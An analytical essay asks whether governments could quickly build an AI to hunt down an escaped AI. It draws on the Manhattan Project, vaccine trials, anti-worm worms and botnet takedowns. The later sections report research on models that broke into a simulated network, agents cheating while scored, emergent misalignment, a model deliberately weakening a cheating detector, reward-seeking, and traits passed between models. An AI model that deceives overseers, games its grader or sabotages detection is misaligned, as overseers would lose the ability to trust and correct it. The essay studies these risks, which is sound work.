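In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction that could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, helped check the idea, and Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes his account. Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium research, later recalled thinking that if the danger was real, "these bombs must never be made", as quoted in Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for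 AI*.

The best-known written version of the calculation is a Los Alamos report from August 1946, a year after Trinity, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. It compares how fast nitrogen nuclei in very hot air release energy by fusing with how fast electrons in the same air lose energy by radiation. The reaction can spread only if the energy is released faster than it is lost.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overstated the danger by assuming that nuclei reacted about as often as their size would allow and that the energy released stayed where it could heat more air. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature they considered, though at the most extreme temperatures losses were only about 1.6 times gains.

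No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to anywhere near those temperatures. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 meters in radius. By a rough calculation, this would have taken on the order of a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if every atom split and all the energy went into the air. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

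The check was a good one for such a rushed project. Physicists raised the danger before the government had spent most of the money, when stopping would have been relatively easy, and they made pessimistic assumptions where they lacked data. They also worked with some of the best-understood forces in physics.

Even so, bomb designers could make large mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had overlooked a reaction in a form of lithium they thought would contribute almost nothing. The ignition calculation had a much larger margin for a bomb like the one at Trinity, but Castle Bravo shows that experts can overlook even the most important process.

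The builders of a counter-AI could not make a comparable calculation. They could try to limit the damage by restricting the system's compute or network access, but nobody knows how to calculate the worst thing a capable AI might do with a given amount of either. A misaligned AI might also behave differently because someone is studying it, which a nitrogen nucleus cannot do.

### What would carry over to a counter-AI

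All three projects had a fairly clear target. Once physicists knew roughly how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed, most of the remaining problems were in engineering and production. Vaccine developers knew which viral protein to aim at, and they could test a vaccine by counting how many volunteers fell ill. A counter-AI project could set a similar target for a detector, but it would have much more trouble defining when an autonomous hunter was safe enough to release.

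None of the projects studied something that could deliberately work against them. The Manhattan Project had a rival in Germany and lost secrets to spies, but the behavior of uranium did not depend on what its scientists planned. The coronavirus evolved, and later variants weakened the vaccines' protection, but it could not read the trial results and plan around them. An escaped AI might do that and also tamper with the tests. The Manhattan Project's schedule is therefore a poor guide to how long a counter-AI would take, even with the same money and talent.

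The bomb project also continued after its original reason had faded. Scientists had justified it by the danger of a Nazi bomb, but by late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was not close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, the only scientist to resign on ethical grounds, and the others kept building a weapon for use against Japan. A counter-AI project might also continue after the need for it had faded. If containment worked better than expected, governments would have a nearly finished system, a staff of thousands and plenty of reasons to find another use for it.

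Warp Speed is the best example of a rushed project that kept its most important test. The vaccine companies ran placebo-controlled trials, most with at least 30,000 volunteers. Two companies paused injections for weeks while experts investigated illnesses among the volunteers. In October 2020, the Food and Drug Administration asked for a median of two months of safety data after the final dose, despite White House pressure for a faster decision. The program saved time by manufacturing vaccines during the trials, and a counter-AI project could similarly prepare for release during safety tests.

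Much of the safety of a vaccine program comes from being able to stop. In April 2021, American regulators recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women out of nearly 7 million recipients developed rare blood clots. Clinics stopped giving it within hours, and the pause lasted ten days while experts reviewed the cases. Stopping the injections was enough to prevent new exposures because the vaccine could not copy itself. A counter-AI that copied itself from machine to machine could keep spreading after its operators discovered a fault. A trial on 30,000 isolated computers might not reveal how it would behave once it could reach all the others.

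## Programs released to remove other programs

People have previously released self-copying programs to remove other programs. The worst damage came from effects that a small trial would probably have missed. Police and companies have also removed malware (malicious software) from other people's computers in more controlled ways.

| Remedy and target | Who gave permission | Time taken | Machines cleaned |
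|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper against Creeper, early 1970s | The programmers themselves | Unknown | Unknown, on a very small network |
| Welchia against Blaster, 2003 | Nobody | One week after Blaster appeared | Unknown |
| Hajime and BrickerBot against Mirai, 2016–17 | Nobody | Months | Few or none for good; BrickerBot disabled devices instead |
| Conficker Working Group, 2009 | Internet registries, mostly by voluntary agreement | 12 weeks to organized blocking | Few; about 7 million still infected that October |
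| Police against Emotet, 2021 | Courts and prosecutors in several countries | About 32 months from investigation to removal | More than 50,000 moved to police servers |
| Police against PlugX, 2024–25 | French prosecutors and a US court, among others | About 16 months after researchers took over a server | About 4,258 in the United States |

### Creeper and Reaper

In 1971, the programmer Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, which traveled between computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and printed a message daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote Reaper. Its only purpose was to find and remove Creeper, according to OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*.

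This hunter/killer program had a very easy task because Creeper did not hide or resist removal, the hunter's author knew exactly how Creeper worked, and the network had only a few dozen computers.

### Welchia

The Blaster worm, a program that copies itself across a network, began spreading on August 11, 2003, through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. A week later, a second worm, Welchia, started entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its unknown author had programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

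Some people at first took Welchia for a "good worm". But Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* describes how the traffic could bring down a company's network when many of its computers tried to download the patch at once. Welchia also added to the load by constantly searching for more machines.

The best-documented damage was to the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, which Welchia reached on the afternoon of August 18. The worm nearly stopped web services on 50,000 PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reported that many users lost email and internet access, but the network never fully crashed and desktop programs still worked. The worm affected only the unclassified part of the network.

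The Navy had spent the previous month testing the patch and was about to install it. "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you," one of the network's managers said of this caution. According to the industry blog Smarter MSP, Blaster had never infected the Navy's network, so Welchia harmed a network that had no Blaster infection to remove. According to the blog, Welchia also disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand. The cash-machine maker Diebold later confirmed infections at two banks. There seems to be no reliable figure for the total cost or for how many computers Welchia patched.

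Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote to a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. One badly designed program was weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, since a slower Welchia might have done much less damage. But the failure would have been hard to predict, because each copy did roughly what its author intended and the trouble came from thousands of them doing it at once. Digital vermin, which would be designed to take up computing power, could cause the same kind of trouble on a much larger scale.

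### The rivals of Mirai

In 2016, a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. Its operators used the devices as a botnet to flood websites with traffic. That October, one such attack made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unreachable for many people.

Researchers discovered Hajime, a rival to Mirai, the same month. It broke into the same kinds of devices and then closed the routes Mirai used to enter. Its author claimed in a message to be "just a white hat", meaning a well-intentioned hacker. The security company Kaspersky estimated in April 2017 that Hajime had spread to about 300,000 devices.

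Hajime's protection was temporary. Symantec, another security company, pointed out that restarting a device removed Hajime and left the old password in place, so the next program to find the device could take it over. Hajime's author, a stranger to the devices' owners, said he meant well, and researchers found no code in Hajime for attacking websites, but he could have added some at any time.

BrickerBot, which the security company Radware reported in April 2017, damaged the software and settings of poorly protected devices so badly that many stopped working. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, called the campaign "Internet Chemotherapy" and claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices before retiring in December 2017. Nobody has confirmed this number. Janit0r also claimed responsibility for an incident in July 2017 in which about 60,000 modems in India stopped working.

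A disabled camera can't join a botnet, so BrickerBot may have achieved its aim on each device it disabled. But it harmed the owners, most of whom had no idea that their devices were part of a fight. It also didn't stop Mirai, whose source code was public and whose variants kept spreading for years. A counter-AI could face the same choice between cleaning a machine and wrecking it, and wrecking is usually easier.

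None of the people who wrote these programs had legal authority to release them. In most countries, breaking into someone's computer is a crime even if the intruder means to repair it.

### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried them all. The worm's author could send the machines new instructions by registering just one of these addresses. Researchers worked out how Conficker generated the list, so they could register the addresses first.

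At first, a few of those fighting the Conficker worm registered the addresses on its lists at their own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how one small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 addresses a day when it asked ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, for financial help on January 28, 2009. Less than a week later, ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI, security researchers and three of the largest registries, the companies that run domains such as .com, met in Atlanta at a conference that most of them were already attending. By February 12, the new Conficker Working Group had registered every address on the worm's lists for the following ten days.

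The group had no legal power to do any of this. ICANN waived its fees, and the registries blocked addresses voluntarily. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, quotes a member who called the group "a coalition of the willing" in which nobody could give orders. China agreed to block .cn addresses sooner than the members had expected. Registries in some other countries wanted a court order, and a few replied that their law did not allow the blocking. The group occasionally shut down a legitimate website by mistake but restored it quickly.

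Conficker's author responded within weeks with a new version. From April 1, it would choose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. Its copies could also pass updates directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to persuade all those countries to cooperate, and it blocked every address on the first day.

The group's strategy still required it to block nearly every address. Each machine would try 500 of the 50,000 addresses. If the group had blocked 99.9 percent of them and the author had registered the remaining 50, about 40 percent of the machines would have reached one of those 50 within a day. In March, the group had already missed two or three addresses on the older lists, which helped the author move nearly a million computers to the new version.

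Members considered it their greatest success that the author never gained control of the botnet. This is largely true of the older versions, which were on most of the infected machines, but less true of the newer one, because in April somebody used its direct links to install fake antivirus software.

The group had much less success at cleaning infected computers, an effort some members called an "absolute failure". It could not tell Conficker to delete itself, because the worm accepted only instructions with its author's secret digital signature. Cleaning therefore depended on millions of owners, many of whom had pirated copies of Windows or never installed updates. Piscitello cites an estimate that about 7 million systems were still infected in October 2009.

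When the Rendon Group asked members of the coalition against the Conficker worm what they would do differently, they most often said they would prepare for a longer effort. One member said nobody began a job related to the worm's encryption because it would have taken at least six months, and they didn't expect the coalition to last that long. Members also wanted clearer goals, an agreed way to make decisions, and two or three paid staff to check the daily lists. Most members were volunteers who worked on Conficker at night and on weekends.

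The group's size was a problem with no good solution. The core members could move quickly because they already knew and trusted one another, but blocking the new version required people in more than 100 countries, and the mailing list grew to at least 300 names. Some members worried that the worm's author was reading the list. Governments coordinating against an escaped AI would have more reason to worry that it was reading their messages.

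Piscitello recommends adding formal arrangements without replacing the voluntary ones. A court order that takes one day can be too late when the list changes every day, but some people and organizations will help only informally. ICANN has since created a fast procedure for releasing registries from contract terms during an attack. The reform is modest, but this sort of preparation would be hard to arrange during a crisis.

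### Emotet

Emotet started in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details. Its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. German authorities opened their investigation in August 2018, and an early lead was the address of a server in Brazil, according to slides by the Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Frankfurt am Main, the prosecutors' office in charge.

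In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's infrastructure (Eurojust and Europol, *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). Foreign police working with the FBI replaced the malware on servers in their jurisdictions with their own file. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that infected computers downloaded this file during their next routine update. The file cut the computers off from the criminals but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

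Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, waited until April 25 to make Emotet delete itself. They wanted time to collect evidence and identify the affected computers so that the owners could clean them thoroughly. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that more than 50,000 systems had switched to the police's servers by mid-April. The FBI listed about 1.6 million infected computers, but its list covered more than nine months, and many owners had presumably cleaned or replaced theirs in the meantime.

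The legal basis varied between countries. In its affidavit for a US search warrant, the FBI stressed that foreign officers, not its own agents, had replaced the file. The Frankfurt prosecutors relied on a "hybrid" court order that combined seizing evidence with technical measures, and found that some partner countries could not do as much. Critics in Germany argued that the BKA had exceeded its powers by changing software on private computers. The operation worked well technically, but Emotet's operators had built a new botnet by that November.

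### PlugX

American prosecutors say hackers working for the Chinese government used PlugX, a spying tool, against targets around the world. One version could spread on USB sticks, and it kept spreading after its operators had apparently abandoned it. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address that this version contacted for commands, for seven dollars. On a typical day, infected machines at between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted Sekoia's server.

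Sekoia found that it could send PlugX a command to delete itself, but it did not want to do this on other people's computers without permission, so it offered governments the choice. French prosecutors and police began removing PlugX in July 2024. Sekoia later said that 34 countries had asked for its data on infections, but only ten had settled the legal terms for removing the infections.

The US Department of Justice obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania in August 2024. The last expired on January 3, 2025, and the department announced the results on January 14. The court issued the warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which since 2016 has let one judge authorize remote searches of hacked computers in many districts. In April 2021, the FBI had deleted hundreds of backdoors that intruders had left on Microsoft email servers,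 with a court's permission but without asking the owners.

The FBI tested the command before sending it, to check that it removed PlugX without affecting the computer's normal functions or collecting its contents. Owners learned of the deletion afterward, through their internet providers. The operation could not reach offline computers and did not clean infected USB sticks.

### Germany's new law

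Germany has since written powers of this kind into law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a government bill introduced in June, would let federal police read, change or delete attack software on other people's computers without telling the owners. Both houses of parliament had approved the powers by late November, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026).

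Under the bill, the Bundespolizei, the federal police who guard borders and railways, need a court order before they enter a private computer in a way that could expose personal data. In their application, they must identify the device or connection and state what they will do and for how long. If the danger is immediate, a senior officer can give the order, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. Police must also limit their changes to data connected with the attack and undo them afterward, as far as technically possible.

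Sven Herpig, writing for the think tank interface about an earlier draft of the bill, warned of collateral damage and said the police's own tools could spread. The bill does allow operations that unavoidably affect third parties. Herpig also objected that several agencies would get overlapping powers.

These rules suit an operation like the one against Emotet, in which police know which computers are connecting to their server. They would work poorly for a program that spreads itself to remove another, because nobody could list in advance the devices it would enter.

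### Why an escaped AI would be harder to remove

The unauthorized programs reached many machines quickly, but they caused harm that their authors either failed to foresee or chose to inflict. The authorized removals were slow and covered only certain machines, though they seem to have done little damage.

The Emotet and PlugX operations were safe largely because police worked through servers that already controlled the malware. They took over the servers, waited for infected computers to connect, and sent a removal instruction, so they never had to release a program that searched for the malware. Neither operation therefore tested the hardest part of a hunter's job, which is finding a target that is trying to hide. Both are good precedents for international cooperation, but they are weak evidence that a hunter would work.

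An escaped AI might have no command server for defenders to seize, because it could make its own decisions. Its copies might exchange messages, but they could sign them digitally, as Conficker's author did. Defenders could then block some of the messages but could not tell the copies to delete themselves. A developer could build a hidden shutdown command into a model before any escape, though a capable model might find and remove it.

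None of these targets could reason or change its own plans. Conficker changed only when someone rewrote it, and its main versions came out several weeks apart. The Working Group needed nearly all of that time to respond. A coalition that depended on daily lists and volunteers would probably fall behind almost at once against an AI that could change its methods in an afternoon.

The Conficker worm could hide on an old office PC because it was tiny and used very little computing power. An escaped frontier model would need much more storage and computing power, so many fewer machines could run it, and their owners would be more likely to notice.

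## Experiments on whether a rushed system could be aligned and checked

A counter-AI would have to break into other people's computers, as Welchia and Hajime did, but on better-defended networks and against an opponent that can adapt. Its builders would also have to align it and check their work within months. No known experiment has tested all of this together, but researchers have tested many of the parts separately. Current models are much better at breaking into computers than people are at checking whether those models are aligned.

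### Breaking into defended networks

The strongest evidence on hacking ability comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range, or complete simulated network, that a model must attack without human help. The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

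Three OpenAI models attempted the range:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before. No model had completed even an easier range, a small and weakly defended network with a planted route, until April. The institute thinks the new results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. One way to meet OpenAI's threshold for that rating is to devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

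Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off. A setup error gave them more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started like an attacker who already had a foothold but no passwords. The network had automated defenses but no security team, cloud systems or real users.

The missing security team matters much more here than the missing safeguards, because an escaped AI would defend the machines it held, while a government project would presumably get the same unrestricted version. Zero Energy also tested only the first part of a hunter's job, since the models did not have to recognize a hidden copy of another AI or remove it without damaging the machine.

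At $168 each, breaking into 100,000 networks like this one would cost about $17 million, which is very little for a group of governments. But some real systems are harder to break into, and a hunter has to enter a machine to clean it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real systems by the security company Irregular. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, far more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 but still fewer than half.

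### Fast repair of known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take over some alignment work. It covered ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

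For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The score combined three to five tests and was zero unless the model improved on every one. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one additional test entirely hidden. They threw out methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

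The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

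The agents reduced but did not eliminate these failures. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

A second experiment was closer to an emergency project. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65 percent on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

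The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. A project that relied on such agents would need to keep checking them, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Why measurable failures are the easier kind

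The agents improved quickly because they got a score soon after each attempt. People had been able to write the tests beforehand because they had seen chatbots fail in these ways many times. Nobody has seen an autonomous hunter refuse to stop when its work is done, so there are no examples from which to build a test.

Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when failures appear only when a system works independently for days. If testing one change to a hunter took three days, a team testing one change at a time could try about 40 in four months. The agents in the experiment tried more than that in two days. With more compute, the team could run more trials at once, but it would still have to wait for each result before building on it.

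There are also tasks where people can't reliably tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what happens when AI agents do research of this sort. The agents might fail to find a way to align the next model, but the developers would at least know this. Or the agents might produce a convincing safety assessment with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Governments would probably delay a counter-AI in the first case and release it in the second.

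### Judging safety plans

A project short of experts might also want to use AI to decide which safety work is worth doing. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared AI safety research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test keeps only comparisons about which they felt strongly confident, which leaves 92 pairs of proposals. *TASTE* estimates that human experts agree with the resulting choices 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

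Guessing would score 50 percent on average, and on 92 pairs it would reach 60 percent about one time in 25, so the model probably had some skill, but not much. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun of the test in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score slightly under 50 percent could be bad luck on so few questions. Still, the model that solved Zero Energy every time showed no sign that it could pick the safety proposals that experts prefer.

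The human figure isn't very reassuring either. Experts disagreed with the preferred answer almost a quarter of the time, even though Baig and colleagues had selected the pairs partly because reviewers were confident about them. Officials in an emergency would face closer choices and have less time to discuss them. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may all be wrong about a kind of system that nobody has built.

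### What attack training could do to a model

A counter-AI built to hunt an escaped system would need training on attack code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it misaligned in areas unrelated to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

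The most useful result for a counter-AI comes from a control experiment in which the user requested the same insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples hardly ever gave misaligned answers. Misalignment seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, so a hunter that learns attacks as part of an honest, authorized defense might avoid the problem. The builders would have to maintain that context throughout training, including in exercises where the hunter deceives its target or breaks into a bystander's machine.

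In another experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when a particular tag appeared in the request. It then often gave misaligned answers when the tag was present, and almost never did otherwise. Testers who didn't know about the tag would have found nothing wrong. For a hunter, the equivalent of the tag could be something found only on real infected machines.

Later studies disagree about how serious the effect is. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behavior by training it on a few hundred harmless examples, which would be easy to do even in an emergency.

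*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an automatic grader rewards the attempts that score well. The model learned to cheat on real coding exercises from Anthropic's training, and it then misbehaved in other ways. When asked to help write a detector for cheating, it deliberately weakened the detector about 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misalignment in tasks where it acted on its own, as a counter-AI would. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, which fits the result from the security class.

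Haste would probably do the most harm during training. Builders with little time would write exercises with more loopholes and would be slower to notice when the model used them.

But *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports much milder effects in models that were first trained to have a particular character. Extreme misalignment stayed at or below 0.5 percent after every kind of further training, including training that rewarded cheating. On a test of lying, models with one type of character training lied in 29.4 percent of cases after cheating training and 25.2 percent after normal coding training. For models with the other type, the rates were 20.0 percent after cheating training and 22.7 percent after normal coding training.

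Attack skill and alignment can also improve together. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol and also better at staying within its authorized scope. Attack training is therefore a manageable risk when developers have time to do it carefully.

### Models that work for the grader

A model can do well in training because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, both kinds of model behave the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

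They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each and trained the copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They broke the promise at these rates:

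| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Believed the grader rewarded finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The late version's behavior depended much more on the grader's preference. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

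OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

Reward-seeking could easily develop in a hunter. Its builders would probably train it in simulated networks, where a program tracks every copy of the escaped AI and counts how many the hunter removes. In the simulation, maximizing this count is the same as clearing the network. On the real internet, nobody knows how many copies exist, so the hunter might instead maximize something its operators can see, such as the number of machines it marks as clean. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to fail in situations like this, where oversight is absent or flawed.

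Two newer papers use mathematics to describe how such habits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation predicts that a trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with success, which in training means reward. This can happen even if the reward isn't defined in terms of the trait. In a small simulation, a trait that went along with good actions became more common, one that went along with bad actions became rarer, and one that no action displayed could not change.

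Suppose a fraction p of a hunter's attempts involve deceiving its operators, and those attempts earn d more reward on average than the rest. The covariance between deception and reward is then p(1 − p)d. With d = 0.2, it is 0.05 when half the attempts are deceptive but only about 0.002 when 1 percent are. By this simple estimate, deception would grow about 25 times more slowly at 1 percent than at 50 percent, so tests early in a short training run might find almost none and miss a rapid increase later.

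Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general way of measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A hunter trained on only one type of network would probably fail on the others, so its builders would want as much variety as possible. If the prediction is right, that variety would also favor reward seeking.

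### Flaws that pass between related models

A counter-AI adapted from the escaped model's weights would inherit its misalignment. Starting from a closely related model is less obviously risky, but a model can pick up a related model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described "subliminal learning" in a paper of that name. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on those lists. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and about 60 percent of the time afterward.

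The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after being trained on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of normal teachers. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

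Mathematics explains part of this result. Let δ be the change in the base model's weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the training data respond to small changes in its weights. If the student takes a small step of size η toward imitating the teacher's outputs, its weights change by approximately ηJᵀJδ. The dot product of this change and δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. So the student's weights move partly in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever the data is about. The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, and it covers only a single small step.

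A counter-AI project would collect a lot of text and code from the escaped AI, and its engineers would want to train on it. If the counter-AI shared a base model with the escaped AI, training it to imitate that material could make it more like the escaped AI, even after people had removed everything that looked harmful. Training a detector only to label the material might be safer, since the experiments tested imitation, but using an unrelated model would remove the need to find out.

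It may be hard to know which models are unrelated. In the experiments, traits passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the researchers linked this to a shared starting point. Outsiders often can't see a commercial model's ancestry, so its developer would have to disclose it to the project. Even unrelated models could share a fault such as reward-seeking, because companies train them in similar ways.

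Building several candidates at once, as Warp Speed did with vaccines, would also be less useful if they all came from the same base model. Suppose that each of five counter-AIs has a 20 percent chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one system is sound is more than 99.9 percent. If all five would inherit the same fault from their base model, that chance falls to 80 percent. A multinational project has an advantage because it could draw on developers in several countries and use one family of models to check another.

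### The models a project would start from

The most capable models available to an emergency project would probably be unreleased ones, some of which developers have had good reasons to hold back. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because the model had reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing. Those abilities would be useful in a counter-AI built to hunt an escaped system.

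A more worrying case came in September, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, which would be one of the worst faults in a counter-AI.

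OpenAI's tests caught the problem, but in a model that came after GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered a significant step forward in alignment. A newer version can therefore be worse than the one before it. About seven weeks after the report, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. This could mean a well-equipped company can fix such a fault in less than two months, or that OpenAI already had another model on the way. An emergency project would need to know which explanation is right before promising a date.

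On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

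This is weaker evidence than a published test, because nobody outside the companies can tell how many employees "many" means or what the models did. A model too dangerous for public use might still be safe enough inside a guarded laboratory, although Anthropic said in response that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Confinement would suit a model that analyzed captured copies of the escaped AI, but it would help little with an autonomous hunter, which would have to operate outside the laboratory.

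If the escaped AI were one of these internal models, governments would have to choose between public models, which would be better tested but weaker than the escaped AI, and models strong enough to match it, which their own developers doubted they could control.

### Testing a system stronger than its testers

The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early Claude Opus 4.8 is one of the few in which a weaker system worked on the alignment of a stronger one. The two were very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capability index. A counter-AI might be much further ahead of the people and models checking it. Builders could try having each model align a slightly stronger one, but mistakes would accumulate. If each step had a 90 percent chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through five steps would be 59 percent.

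Tests also stop being informative once a system passes all of them. The UK institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Since GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time, the range can't measure how much more the model could do, and the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Officials who wanted to limit a hunter to what it could safely handle would need to know the upper limit of its abilities.

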